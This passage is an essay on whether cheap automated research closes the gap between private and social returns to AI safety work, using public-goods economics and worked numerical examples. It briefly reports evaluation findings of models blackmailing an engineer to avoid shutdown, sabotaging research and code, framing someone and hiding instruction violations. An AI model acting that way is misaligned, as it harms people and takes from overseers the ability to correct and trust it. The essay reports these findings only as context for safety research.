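# Does cheap automated research labour close the gap between private and social returns to AI safety work?

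## Why safety research is undersupplied, and the argument that automation will fix it

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm through accident, misuse or unintended behaviour. Much of it is done by the companies that build the most capable systems, and universities, charities and government institutes also contribute. Whoever pays for the research usually captures only part of its value, because other developers can use the findings and the public benefits from safer systems without paying. Economists would therefore expect too little of it to be done. AI agents can now do some of this research for a few dollars an hour, and the question is whether the shortfall will close as the work gets cheaper.

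### A training method that others can copy

In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes how it changed the training of its Claude models. Earlier tests had placed models from several companies in fictional office scenarios, and some had blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. Anthropic first trained one model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI system declines a similar chance to misbehave. Across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), this reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model gives careful advice to a human user facing an ethical dilemma, reduced the rate to around 1 per cent. This set contained three million tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text) and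 matched the result from a set of imitation test scenarios 28 times as large.

Anthropic got safer products out of this research. That benefit is part of the *private return*, the value of research to whoever pays for it. But other developers have the same problem. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in experiments. Kutasov and colleagues hope that other companies will apply their techniques. Outsiders posting as LASR-Callum have trained a downloadable Chinese model, Qwen3.6-27B, on "difficult advice" data, and they report that misconduct fell from 65.5 to 19.5 per cent when such data made up 40 per cent of the mix. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a short table on a download page, but it illustrates how a method can spread. Large developers also borrow methods. OpenAI's *How far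 does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines whether a training approach published by an outside team carries over to frontier models. The *social return* is the value of the research to everyone, including the payer, these other users and the people whom a misbehaving model might have harmed.

A training method is costly to find, but one developer can use it without leaving less for others. Once it is public, it is also hard to keep others from using it, and a good with both features is a *public good*. A good is *excludable* if its owner can withhold it from those who do not pay or lack approval. Anthropic's method was excludable until it was published, and a small part of it may still be. Kutasov and colleagues warn that undocumented details of the company's training set-up may matter to anyone who tries to repeat the results.

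### How much would be enough

With an ordinary good, such as a seat on a train, each buyer weighs the price against his or her own benefit. A published study serves all its users at once, so its cost has to stand against the benefits of all of them together. The economist Paul Samuelson gave the rule in 1954. Supply of a public good is efficient when everyone's marginal benefits, added up, equal its marginal cost, where "marginal" refers to one more unit of the good. For *n* beneficiaries and a quantity *Q*, the *Samuelson condition* is

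MB₁(Q) + MB₂(Q) + … + MBₙ(Q) = MC(Q)

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, could all use studies of some kind of model misconduct, and each study costs $60,000. The invented values below are in thousands of dollars, and they decline because the most useful study comes first.

| Study | Value to A | Value to B | Value to C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 50 | 30 | 150 |
| Second | 50 | 35 | 20 | 105 |
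| Third | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Fourth | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Together, the three developers value the third study at exactly its cost and the fourth at less, so the efficient number is three. If each developer decides alone, A pays for the first study, which is worth $70,000 to A, and B and C use it for free. Nobody pays for the second, because even A values it at only $50,000. *Voluntary provision*, the amount that people or organisations pay for when each decides alone, is therefore one study. The second study would have brought $105,000 of benefit for $60,000, and the third would have broken even, so the developers forgo a net benefit of $45,000, which is called the *welfare loss*.

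The table includes only benefits to developers. Adding a column for the public would raise the total benefits, and therefore the efficient number of studies, but would not change A's incentive to buy studies.

### Work that benefits its buyer

Some safety work benefits almost only the firm that does it. A travel agency loses reputation if its customer-service chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Retraining the chatbot on the agency's own data helps the agency and hardly anyone else, so the agency has good reason to pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses this example to introduce a mathematical model in which one company supplies an AI model to several competing firms. Safety training by a firm benefits only that firm, while safety training by the provider benefits all of them.

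In the model, the competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because each gains on its rivals by having fewer costly accidents. The provider may spend too little, because it recovers its spending through access fees that it negotiates separately with each customer, and it captures only part of what its work is worth to them. The customers would collectively be willing to pay for more, but separate negotiations never produce that payment.

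If a provider charges subscriptions, captures half of each customer's gain, and needs 10,000 training examples to match the effect of 100 of the customer's own, Tsoy's formulas imply that it would do roughly a quarter of the safety training that would maximise industry profit. Making the provider's training cheaper does not change that fraction as long as customers still do some training themselves. The model covers everyday errors that more data can reduce, but not catastrophic risks.

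For those risks the private incentive is probably weaker still. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that competition pushes companies to stop their models inventing facts, because doing so wins customers. Preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers in the short term. The incentive to fund exploratory research is also weak, because the funder bears a large upfront cost and competitors get much of the benefit. Trout's evidence of neglect includes press accounts of hurried testing for dangerous capabilities and a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted more priority for safety research. This evidence is suggestive at best. Wanting more priority for safety research doesn't mean that a respondent has compared its marginal benefit with its marginal cost, and Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, is arguing for compulsory insurance.

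The two sorts of work overlap. Anthropic had a commercial reason to stop its models from blackmailing people, and it paid for research that also benefited everyone else. A large private return can therefore sometimes lead a company to fund a public good, as A's did for the first study. The shortfall should be worst where general findings do little to improve the finder's own products.

### Two accounts of the market failure

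In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), an Oxford-led paper, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues ask whether the concept of a global public good, familiar from climate and disease control, applies to AI safety. They classify goods by whether one party's use leaves less for others and whether an owner can keep others out. An oil reserve has both properties and is a private good. Ocean fish have only the first. A satellite network has only the second and is a "club good", as is a safety method that a developer keeps to itself. A stable climate has neither and is a public good. They put much safety knowledge in the same category because findings that a company protects for a while end up shaping practice across the field.

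Everyone benefits from safety, but whoever acts bears the costs, so each company or country has a reason to wait for others to pay. Economists call this free-riding. Blomquist and colleagues add a complication specific to AI: some safety techniques also make models more capable, or depend on capable models, and governments may want to keep such techniques from their rivals. That weakens the claim that safety knowledge spreads by itself, because a method that could be shared can still stay secret for years if its holder sees an advantage in secrecy.

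The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, observes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many of the harms fall on third parties. If someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim may never have been a customer of the developer. This problem differs from free-riding. Even if a safeguard were useless to every other company, its developer would still spend too little on it, because the people it protects do not pay for it. Cheaper research makes more safeguards worth funding, but it does not make companies treat harm to third parties as their own loss.

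Bengio and colleagues also describe a competitive disadvantage of safety work that does not appear in research budgets. A company that delays a release for further testing may lose market share to a less cautious one, and countries may face the same trade-off if they believe that others are not taking comparable measures. Fast automated testing could shorten the delay, but it could also let everyone release sooner with no more testing than before.

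Both accounts give good reasons to expect a shortfall, but they do not estimate its size, and we cannot infer the size from the direction of the incentives alone.

### The argument from cheap research

The hope that automation will close the gap rests on the intuition that selfish buying matters less when studies are nearly free. In the example, at $60,000 a study, developer A buys one when three would be efficient. At $20,000, A buys three for its own use, and the efficient number is four. At a price close to zero, A might as well buy every study that anyone could want, and the other two developers could free-ride without much harm. Other values in the table would give different patterns as the price falls.

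To get from there to a conclusion about AI safety, the argument needs four premises:

1. When a public good becomes cheap enough, voluntary provision approaches the efficient amount.
2. AI labour lowers the full cost of safety research.
3. The new capacity goes to safety work of public value.
4. Those who hold the results release them.

The premise about voluntary provision comes from economic theory, and Tsoy's constant fraction suggests that lower costs can increase both the amount supplied and the amount needed.

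The premise about cost concerns *automated research labour*, meaning work by AI agents that propose ideas, write code, run experiments and report results. We have direct evidence that such agents can do useful safety work. Researchers at Anthropic reported in August 2026 that agents had devised training methods against common failures such as deception. The best method outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers and remained effective on a model 4.5 times as large. This is stronger evidence of the agents' ability than of their cost. The word "full" in the premise covers computing power for experiments, access to the models under study, and the time of people who check the results, and any of these could make up most of the cost once the labour is cheap.

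The direction of automated research matters because an agent that can search for a general remedy against deception can equally well work on the travel agency's chatbot, or on making the next model more capable. The developer chooses among these tasks, guided by the private return.

Whether to release the findings is another separate decision. Developers publish some of what they find. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way of training a model to report its own violations of instructions. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions without admitting it in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. The method exposes bad behaviour rather than preventing it, but any developer with the means can try it. Examples like this one and Anthropic's don't show how often developers publish, because outsiders never see the work that a company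 keeps to itself. They also come from a period when people did most of the research. A company whose agents produce hundreds of findings a month might publish them all or might not bother.

One of two rival conclusions is that the gap persists. This follows if voluntary provision fails to catch up with the efficient amount, if developers use the new capacity for their own products, or if they keep the useful results to themselves. Research would become cheaper and more abundant, perhaps enormously so, but the public part of it would still fall well short of what its benefits justify.

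The other is that the constraint moves, which undermines the premise about cost. Labour becomes cheap, but research remains expensive because it needs other inputs that are still expensive. Blomquist and colleagues themselves distinguish safety knowledge, which others can share, from the computing power, funding and specialist talent that produce it, which are scarce and excludable. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything outsiders can use, and that independent researchers often lack the computing resources to study training as the companies do. A charity could then hire a thousand automated researchers for very little and have nothing for them to run experiments on. Whoever owned the scarce inputs would decide which research went ahead, and could charge for access.

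The rival explanations could both be true, since a few developers might hold the scarce inputs and also prefer private work, but they imply different remedies. If the gap persists because those who pay for research capture too little of its value, a funder can narrow it by paying for public research directly. If computing power or model access limits the work, spending the same money on more agents achieves very little, and the funder should buy access instead.

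## Four measures of the gap, and what a fall in cost does to each

If the full cost of safety research does fall, the argument from cheap research still depends on the premise that parties deciding independently will voluntarily buy close to the efficient amount of a public good once it is cheap enough. Whether they do depends on how quickly the value of further research declines and on what "close" means. There are at least four ways to measure the gap, and a fall in cost can shrink it by one measure while widening it by another.

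### Dividing and subtracting

The calculations in this section illustrate standard theory. Their numbers are invented unless a source is named, and they are not estimates for AI safety.

The model has *n* parties who value research equally. *G* is the amount of research and *c* is the cost of one unit. Each party's marginal benefit falls as *G* grows and does not depend on the party's wealth. Spiegel's *An example of public goods* makes a similar assumption about two identical agents so that the analysis can ignore everything else they buy. Each party also takes the others' purchases as given, as the two consumers do in the textbook chapter *Public Goods*.

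If the parties buy any research at all, they stop at the amount where one more unit is worth exactly *c* to each of them. That unit is worth *nc* to all of them together. Two measures of the gap follow directly:

ratio of social to private marginal return = nc / c = n

difference between them, per unit = nc − c = (n − 1)c

Whether cheap research closes the gap between private and social returns depends first on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or a difference. With 100 parties and a cost of $60,000 a study, the marginal study is worth $60,000 to whoever pays for it and $6 million to everyone. The ratio is 100 and the difference is $5.94 million. If the cost falls to $600, the parties buy more studies, including much less valuable ones, until the marginal study is worth $600 to each party and $60,000 in total. The ratio is still 100, but the difference has shrunk to $59,400.

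The ratio matters to an outside funder such as a charity. At either cost, a dollar spent on one more study brings $100 of benefit, provided the parties do not cut back their own purchases in response. The charity therefore has no reason to think its money has stopped being useful just because studies are cheaper.

A ratio of 100 would be extreme for ordinary research and development (R&D). *How effective are R&D tax incentives?* (Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that R&D returns 21 per cent to the firm that pays for it and 55 per cent to society, a ratio of about 2.6. The ratio could be higher for safety research, since many of the people it protects are not the developer's customers, but the estimate does not cover safety research.

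The other two measures are amounts. The first is the shortfall in quantity, stated either as the number of missing units or as the share of the efficient amount that the parties buy. Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, prefer the term "easy riding" to "free riding" because most contributors give something, but less than they should. They proposed an index of the extent of easy riding when economists generally accepted that no such measure existed. The second is the welfare loss, which is the net benefit forgone on the missing units.

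The quantity shortfall and the welfare loss are harder to know than the ratio and the difference, because they depend on the whole curve of marginal benefits, including the value of research that nobody has bought, rather than on one point. Economists usually assume a shape for the curve, and here the answer depends on which shape they assume.

### If more research always has some value

A convenient shape is one in which a given percentage fall in cost always has the same effect, in percentage terms, on the amount wanted:

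MB(G) = A·G^(−1/ε)

Here *A* sets how valuable research is, and ε is the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage rise in the amount wanted when the cost falls by one per cent. When ε is large, marginal benefit declines slowly, so a lower cost makes much more research worth buying. Marginal benefit never reaches zero, however much research there is.

A party deciding alone buys until its own marginal benefit equals the cost, while efficiency requires that *n* times that benefit equal the cost. Solving each condition for *G* gives

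voluntary amount = (A/c)^ε

efficient amount = (nA/c)^ε

share provided = voluntary amount / efficient amount = n^(−ε)

The cost of research cancels out of the share. As research gets cheaper, both amounts grow in the same proportion, so voluntary provision never catches up.

To get the welfare loss, integrate *n*·MB(G) − c from the voluntary amount to the efficient amount. For any ε other than 1, the result is

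welfare loss = K·A^ε·c^(1−ε), where K = (n^ε − εn + ε − 1)/(ε − 1)

*K* depends only on the number of parties and the elasticity, so cost matters only through the term c^(1−ε). When ε = 1, the integral is instead A(n ln n − n + 1), which does not depend on cost.

The table shows what happens when *n* = 100, *A* = 1 and the cost falls a hundredfold, from 1 to 0.01.

| ε | Share provided | Voluntary amount | Efficient amount | Welfare loss |
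|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1 → 10 | 10 → 100 | 81 → 8.1 |
| 1 | 1% | 1 → 100 | 100 → 10,000 | 361.5 → 361.5 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1 → 10,000 | 10,000 → 100 million | 9,801 → 980,100 |

As the cost falls, each missing unit adds a hundredth as much to the loss in every row, because the units at issue are now worth less. But more units are missing. At ε = 0.5 their number rises tenfold, so the loss falls tenfold. At ε = 1 their number rises a hundredfold, so the loss stays the same. At ε = 2 their number rises ten-thousandfold, so the loss rises a hundredfold.

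Cheaper research makes everyone better off here, even though the welfare loss grows. At ε = 2, the fall in cost raises the parties' actual net benefit from 199 to 19,900 and the best attainable net benefit from 10,000 to a million. The market failure is proportionally unchanged, because the parties miss out on 98 per cent of the best attainable net benefit both before and after the fall.

### How strongly research responds to its cost

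With this shape of curve, you can tell which row of the table applies from whether the parties' total spending rises or falls as research gets cheaper. Voluntary spending is the cost times the voluntary amount, or A^ε·c^(1−ε), and the welfare loss is *K* times that. So if spending rises, the loss rises too.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had dropped by more than 90 per cent since 2023, while spending on large language models had doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, called this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which total spending on a resource rises as it becomes cheaper to use. If demand for safety research behaved the same way, ε would be above 1 and the loss would be growing. But the two figures cover different periods, so they don't yield an elasticity. Models also improved a great deal in the meantime, which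 would raise demand at any given price. And companies buy most of those tokens for purposes unrelated to safety.

Research on tax relief gives more careful estimates, because a tax credit lowers the cost of R&D without changing what the R&D is worth. Studies of whole countries and industries put the elasticity at around 0.5, while several recent studies of individual firms put it between 1.5 and 4. Appelt and colleagues used tax and survey records from 19 countries to trace this difference to two causes. First, in an average country and industry, fewer than half of the firms that do R&D receive the relief. Second, the elasticity is above 1.5 for small and medium-sized firms that do relatively little R&D, but essentially zero for firms that are both large and R&D-intensive, and large firms do most of the research.

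Appelt and colleagues find that small firms respond strongly partly because they are short of credit, so the estimated elasticities reflect which firms need cash as well as how fast the value of research declines. Taking an elasticity near zero at face value is therefore too generous for the leading AI developers, which are large and R&D-intensive. It would imply that a lower cost hardly changes how much research they want and, in the model, that the shortfall is small.

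The elasticity also depends on the time frame. *Do R&D Tax Credits Work?* (Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen, 2000) found that in nine rich countries a 10 per cent fall in the cost of R&D raises the amount of R&D by 1 per cent in the short run and by just under 10 per cent in the long run. The long-run figure implies an elasticity close to 1, the value at which the welfare loss does not change with cost. However, tax credits cut the cost of research by only a fraction, and the same elasticity may not apply to a hundredfold fall.

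If ordinary R&D has a ratio of 2.6, voluntary provision is about 62 per cent of the efficient amount with an elasticity of 0.5 and about 15 per cent with an elasticity of 2, whatever the cost. These shares are much higher than those in the table because the ratio is much smaller.

They also assume that everyone's benefits decline at the same rate. All the estimates describe what firms want for themselves, but the efficient amount also depends on what the research is worth to other people. Suppose developers' own demand has an elasticity of 0.5 and everyone's combined demand has an elasticity of 2. A hundredfold fall in cost then multiplies the voluntary amount by 10 and the efficient amount by 10,000, so the share provided, which is constant in the simple model, falls by a factor of 1,000.

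There is a theoretical reason to expect ε to be near 1 for a whole field of research. In an essay on prioritising research, Owen Cotton-Barratt considers a field with many separate problems, some thousands of times harder than others. If hard problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones, and researchers solve the easy ones first, each doubling of total effort solves roughly the same number of additional problems and brings roughly the same additional benefit. Total benefit then grows with the logarithm of effort, so marginal benefit is inversely proportional to effort, which means ε = 1.

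The lecture notes *Examples of public goods decision processes, given logarithmic valuation* (2011) work out this case for parties with unequal interests. Without coordination, the party that values the good most sets the amount, while the efficient amount depends on the sum of everyone's valuations. A developer with 5 per cent of the total interest in safety research would therefore buy 5 per cent of the efficient amount, whether a study costs $60,000 or $6.

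### If there can be enough research

In the constant-elasticity model the hundred-thousandth study is still worth something to every party. The opposite assumption is that benefits run out. Let each party's marginal benefit be a straight line,

MB(G) = a − bG

so that the first unit is worth *a*, each further unit is worth *b* less than the one before, and nobody has any use for more than *a/b* units. Economists call this satiation.

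The efficient amount is (na − c)/(nb), and the voluntary amount is (a − c)/b, or zero whenever the formula for either gives a negative number. The welfare loss then takes three forms:

- If *c* is above *na*, even the first unit costs more than it is worth to everyone together. The efficient amount is zero and so is the loss.
- If *c* is between *a* and *na*, research is worth doing but no single party will pay for it. The loss is the whole of the net benefit forgone, (na − c)²/(2nb), and it grows as the cost falls.
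- If *c* is below *a*, the parties buy some research themselves. The shortfall is (n − 1)c/(nb) units. The first missing unit has a net value of (n − 1)c and the last has none, so the loss is the area of a triangle, (n − 1)²c²/(2nb), and it shrinks to zero with the cost.

In another example with 100 parties, the first study is worth $10,000 to each party, and each later study is worth $10 less than the one before. No party gains from studies beyond the 1,000th.

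| Cost of a study | Voluntary amount | Efficient amount | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $500,000 | 0 | 500 | $125 million |
| $100,000 | 0 | 900 | $405 million |
| $10,000 | 0 | 990 | $490 million |
| $1,000 | 900 | 999 | $4.9 million |
| $100 | 990 | 999.9 | $49,005 |

When the cost falls a hundredfold, from $1 million to $10,000, the loss rises from zero to $490 million. Another hundredfold fall, to $100, nearly eliminates the loss. The gap widens before it closes, so someone who saw only the early part of the decline would conclude that cheaper research was making the market failure worse.

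The widening is familiar from the economics of pollution, where a cut in emissions is a public good for all the countries downwind. Finus (2004), in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, explains that when cuts are expensive relative to their benefits, even full cooperation would call for only modest ones, so countries lose little by acting alone. When cuts are cheap, the efficient amount is larger, and so is the loss from failing to cooperate. Finus's example is the gases that destroy the ozone layer, where cheap substitutes made much deeper cuts worthwhile.

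The gap never closes in a model from a chapter published by the FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency. Unlike in the table above, there is no point at which countries have enough abatement. Each of *N* countries gains *w* from every unit of total abatement, however much there has already been, and bears a cost of cq²/2 for its own contribution *q*. The loss from acting alone is w²N(N − 1)²/(2c), so halving the cost parameter *c* doubles the loss. In the chapter's example, ten countries acting alone achieve 400 units of abatement when 4,000 would be efficient, and they forgo 162,000 of a possible 200,000 in net benefit.

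All these losses arise when the parties decide alone. They could instead agree to share the cost, but a lower cost does not reliably make agreement easier. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, note that in the leading models of environmental treaties, a lower cost either leaves participation unchanged or reduces it. They also show that this result depends on the assumed shape of the cost curve, and that with other shapes a large enough cut in cost can sustain an agreement of any size.

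In the satiation model the loss peaks where *c* = *a*, the point at which a single party first finds research worth buying. AI developers already pay for some kinds of safety research, so for those kinds the loss may already have peaked, and further falls in cost should reduce it. For research that no developer finds worth buying, a lower cost still increases the loss. This is one reason not to expect a single answer for safety research as a whole.

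The peak also makes the test based on spending unreliable. If the cost per study in the example falls from $10,000 to $5,000, the parties go from buying nothing to spending $2.5 million on 500 studies, while the loss falls from $490 million to about $123 million. Rising spending indicates a growing loss only if elasticity is roughly constant, and under satiation it isn't.

### Research that costs nothing

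At zero marginal cost, the Samuelson condition requires everyone's marginal benefits to add up to zero. If nobody is harmed by research they have no use for, this means supplying research until nobody gains from more.

That is a demanding standard. When studies are free and elasticity is constant, somebody always gains from more of them, so the efficient amount is infinite and any finite supply falls short. With satiation, the efficient amount is finite. In the example it is 1,000 studies, and each party, deciding alone, would be willing to commission them all. The ratio of social to private return, which stayed at *n* as the cost fell, is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

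But this result depends on the parties being identical. Suppose developers have no use for more than 600 studies, while other people would benefit from up to 1,000. Even if research is free, developers stop at 600. The remaining 400 happen only if one of those other people can commission them, and a member of the public who would be safer if a model were better understood has no obvious way to do so. Satiation closes the gap if those who can commission research are the last to run out of uses for it, but if they run out first, part of the loss remains even when research is free.

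A weaker condition than satiation would be enough to eliminate the welfare loss as the cost falls towards zero, though not to bring the share provided up to the efficient level. The condition is that every extra study has some value, but the total value of all possible studies has a ceiling. The voluntary amount then grows without limit as the cost falls, and the value of the missing studies shrinks to nothing. In the row with ε = 0.5, for example, the parties always buy a tenth of the efficient amount, yet the loss vanishes because the other nine-tenths become nearly worthless. When ε is 1 or more, there is no such ceiling.

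### Whether safety research has an end

A ceiling seems plausible at first sight, because safety research cannot prevent more harm than would otherwise occur. If the expected harm from a particular model is finite, so is the total value of research on making it safe. An elasticity of 1 or more could then hold over some range of costs, but not all the way to zero.

Individual problems can also be solved completely. Cotton-Barratt's examples of problems whose difficulty nobody knows in advance include building an economical fusion reactor and settling Goldbach's conjecture about prime numbers. Once someone has a correct proof of the conjecture, a further proof adds much less. The logarithmic rule for a single problem comes from treating every order of magnitude of difficulty as equally likely. The Global Priorities Project points out that this cannot be right over an unlimited range, because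 the probabilities would not add up to one.

Some safety problems look like this. After Anthropic's training on ethical advice, only about 1 per cent of misconduct is left for further work to remove, as measured by the same tests. The underlying problem may not be nearly solved, since a model might still misbehave in situations that the tests leave out.

A whole field may look as though it could absorb unlimited effort until shortly before all its problems are solved. Cotton-Barratt gives an example with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the one before, and researchers who spread their effort evenly over all the unsolved problems. Solving all 100 takes 2,484 units of work. The researchers have solved 58 problems after 1,000 units and 81 after 2,000. Between those two points the marginal value of effort falls by a factor of only 1.4, rather than halving as it would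 under the logarithmic rule. This slower fall corresponds to an elasticity of about 2, the case in which cheaper research makes the loss grow. The remaining problems are all solved less than 500 units later.

Cotton-Barratt doubts that many fields behave this way. The classification of finite simple groups, a huge but bounded project in mathematics, might be an exception. He argues that more often the number of questions grows as people do more work. Safety research so far fits that description better. For instance, a successful training method raises the question of whether it works on other models. Each new generation of models may also bring failures that nobody had reason to study before.

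A ceiling on total value may also be too high to matter. Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. A study that lowered its probability by one in a billion would be worth $10,000, so nobody should commission it at $60,000, but society as a whole should at $600. For risks of this size, a fall in cost keeps making more studies with tiny effects worth doing, and the supply of such studies could outlast any fall in cost now in prospect. Most of their value would also go to people other than the developer, whose own losses in a catastrophe cannot exceed what the company is worth.

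The case for satiation is therefore good for a well-defined failure in a particular model, which the developer wants fixed about as much as its users do. It is much weaker for research on rare catastrophes, where further work is likely to keep benefiting everyone else long after the developer stops finding it worthwhile.

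## When one party will pay alone, and when contributors wait for each other

The calculations so far left out budgets. A funder has limited money, and what it gives depends on what others already give. If a government starts paying for safety research, a company may decide to pay for less. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) sets out the standard model of this behaviour.

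### How one gift displaces another

Each contributor divides a fixed income between research and everything else it wants. It cares about the total amount of research, whoever pays, and takes the other gifts as given. In equilibrium, no contributor wants to change its own gift if the others keep theirs the same. The key assumption is that a richer contributor would want more research and also more of everything else. An extra $1,000 from someone else is like $1,000 of extra income that has already been spent on research. The contributor would have spent only part of that income on research, so it reduces its own gift and spends the money it saves on other things.

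Cornes and Hartley (2003), in *Aggregative Public Good Games*, find the equilibrium by working out what each contributor would be giving at every possible total. Each would give less at a higher total, so the sum of the gifts can equal the assumed total at only one point, which is the only equilibrium. Ley (1996), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, shows that there could be several equilibria if people wanted less of the public good as they grew richer.

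Suppose a foundation has $9 million, a company has $6 million and a study costs $100,000. Each tries to maximise the money it keeps multiplied by the total number of studies, a convenient form that Cornes and Hartley also use. With income *m*, cost *c* and a total of *Q* studies, a contributor buys

q = m/c − Q, or nothing if that is negative

The two buy 50 studies between them, when 75 would be efficient. The table shows what happens after various changes to this starting point.

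| Change | Foundation buys | Company buys | Government buys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| $1 million moves from foundation to company | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| Government taxes each $1 million to buy studies | 30 | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Government taxes each $2 million to buy studies | 15 | 0 | 40 | 55 |
| Government taxes the public $3 million to buy studies | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
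| Cost of a study halves | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 |

The transfer changes who pays but not how much research gets done. Peter Warr first proved this *neutrality* result in 1983, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian extended it. The $1 million tax has no effect for the same reason. Each contributor cuts its gift by exactly the amount of the tax, which economists call *crowding out*. Neutrality ends when a tax or transfer takes more from someone than they were giving. The company was giving only $1 million, so it cannot offset a $2 million tax, and the total rises. Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, argue that this limit matters in practice because voluntary supply in a large economy falls far short of the efficient amount, so a government that wants to get close to that amount will have to tax people well beyond what they give.

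Money from people who were giving nothing does raise the total, but by less than the full amount. In the example, 30 studies paid for by the public add only 10, because the foundation and the company buy 20 fewer. This offset grows with the number of contributors. Under Cornes and Hartley's formula, if ten similar contributors would each put half of any extra income into research, an additional dollar raises total spending by only 9 cents.

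This exact result depends on contributors knowing each other's circumstances. *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods* finds that when incomes are private information, a dollar of public money can displace less than a dollar of gifts, exactly a dollar, or more.

### Why a lower cost is not neutral

Contributors can offset a transfer by adjusting their gifts, because a transfer doesn't change the cost of an additional study, but they have no reason to offset a fall in that cost. If they kept buying the same number of studies, each would have money left over and could buy more research at a lower price. Cornes and Hartley prove that an equal percentage fall in everyone's costs always raises the total they provide. In the table, halving the cost doubles that total. The efficient number also doubles, to 150, so the contributors still provide two-thirds of it, as the constant-elasticity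 model predicts when ε is 1.

A subsidy does not always make a public good cheaper for the donor. In one of Andreoni and Bergstrom's models, the government charges fixed taxes, refunds part of each gift and spends the remaining revenue on the public good itself. With a refund of 30 per cent, a donor who gives another dollar gets 30 cents back, but the government then has 30 cents less to spend. The donor pays 70 cents and the total rises by 70 cents, so each extra dollar of the public good still costs the donor a dollar. In another model, taxes rise to cover the refund. Other taxpayers then bear most of the 30 cents, the total rises by the full dollar, and a higher subsidy always increases supply. Cheaper AI labour lowers the cost of a study without anyone having to make up the difference.

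Not every contributor gains, however. Cornes and Hartley give an example in which a 10 per cent fall in cost raises the total from 0.67 to 0.78 units. One contributor responds by giving much more, which lets the other give less, and the first ends up worse off.

### Paying alone

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argued that large groups often fail to act on their common interests. Olson made an exception for the *privileged group*, in which at least one member gains enough from a good to pay for all of it. The three developers in the opening example are a privileged group for the first study, which costs $60,000 and is worth $70,000 to A. Lower costs make a group privileged for more studies. If each study cost $40,000, A would also pay alone for the second, but not for the third, even though the third would still be worth doing.

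The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that even when no member of a group would gain by paying alone, a few members may gain by acting together. The second study costs $60,000 and is worth $50,000 to A, $35,000 to B and $20,000 to C. A could share the cost with either B or C so that both contributors gain, but B and C would each prefer that the other contribute.

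A lower cost can also create a new reason to wait. If the first study costs $60,000, only A would buy it alone, so A gains nothing by waiting. If it costs $40,000, B would also buy it alone, since it is worth $50,000 to B, and each would rather the other paid. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's model has no such stand-off because contributors can give any amount. When a study must be funded in full or not at all, A paying alone and B paying alone are both equilibria. The two might delay or, if neither can see the other's plans, both pay for the same study.

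A large foundation is the funder most likely to pay alone, because it counts benefits to strangers as a reason to give. If it had unlimited money and no other causes, it could fund the efficient amount of research by itself. But it stops when another study would do less good than the same money spent on, say, public health. Its funding also lets a company with an interest in the same research give less.

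A government has a larger budget and can tax people who would give nothing voluntarily. But it answers to its own residents. If they receive a tenth of the worldwide benefit, it has reason to stop funding studies when the next one's worldwide benefit would be ten times its cost, however cheap studies become.

A leading developer pays for research that makes its own products safer, as Anthropic did with its work on blackmail. It may also have the best AI agents, and so the lowest costs. Suppose four developers have equal budgets, equal costs and the preferences used above. Together they supply 40 per cent of the efficient amount of research. If one developer's cost then halves, the other three stop contributing and that developer does all the research. The total rises by a quarter, but the efficient amount doubles, because every study could now be done at the lower cost. The share of the efficient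 amount supplied therefore drops to 25 per cent, and it stays there however much further that developer's cost falls.

The low-cost developer is also worse off at first when its cost falls, because the others withdraw their contributions. In this example its cost has to fall by about 61 per cent before it is better off than at the start. Cornes and Hartley note that such effects matter if parties can choose how productive to become before they decide what to contribute. A developer that expects rivals to rely on it has a reason to keep its agents on private work, although the efficiency it gains there may be worth far more than the contributions it would lose.

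The parties that give nothing could do better by paying the one that gives. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, describe a case with three people, only one of whom contributes. If the other two each give the contributor a dollar, and the extra provision is worth more than a dollar to each of them, everyone gains. But each would prefer that the other pay, so the arrangement requires collective action.

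### Evidence on cheaper giving

The theory predicts that contributors respond to cost, and the most direct tests of this are laboratory experiments. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) uses a game in which each player receives tokens in each of ten rounds. Players earn one cent for each token they keep, while each token they give to the group pays a smaller amount to every member, including the giver. At a return of 0.30, for example, each member gets 0.3 cents. The group earns most if everyone gives everything, but a purely selfish player gives nothing at any return below 1.

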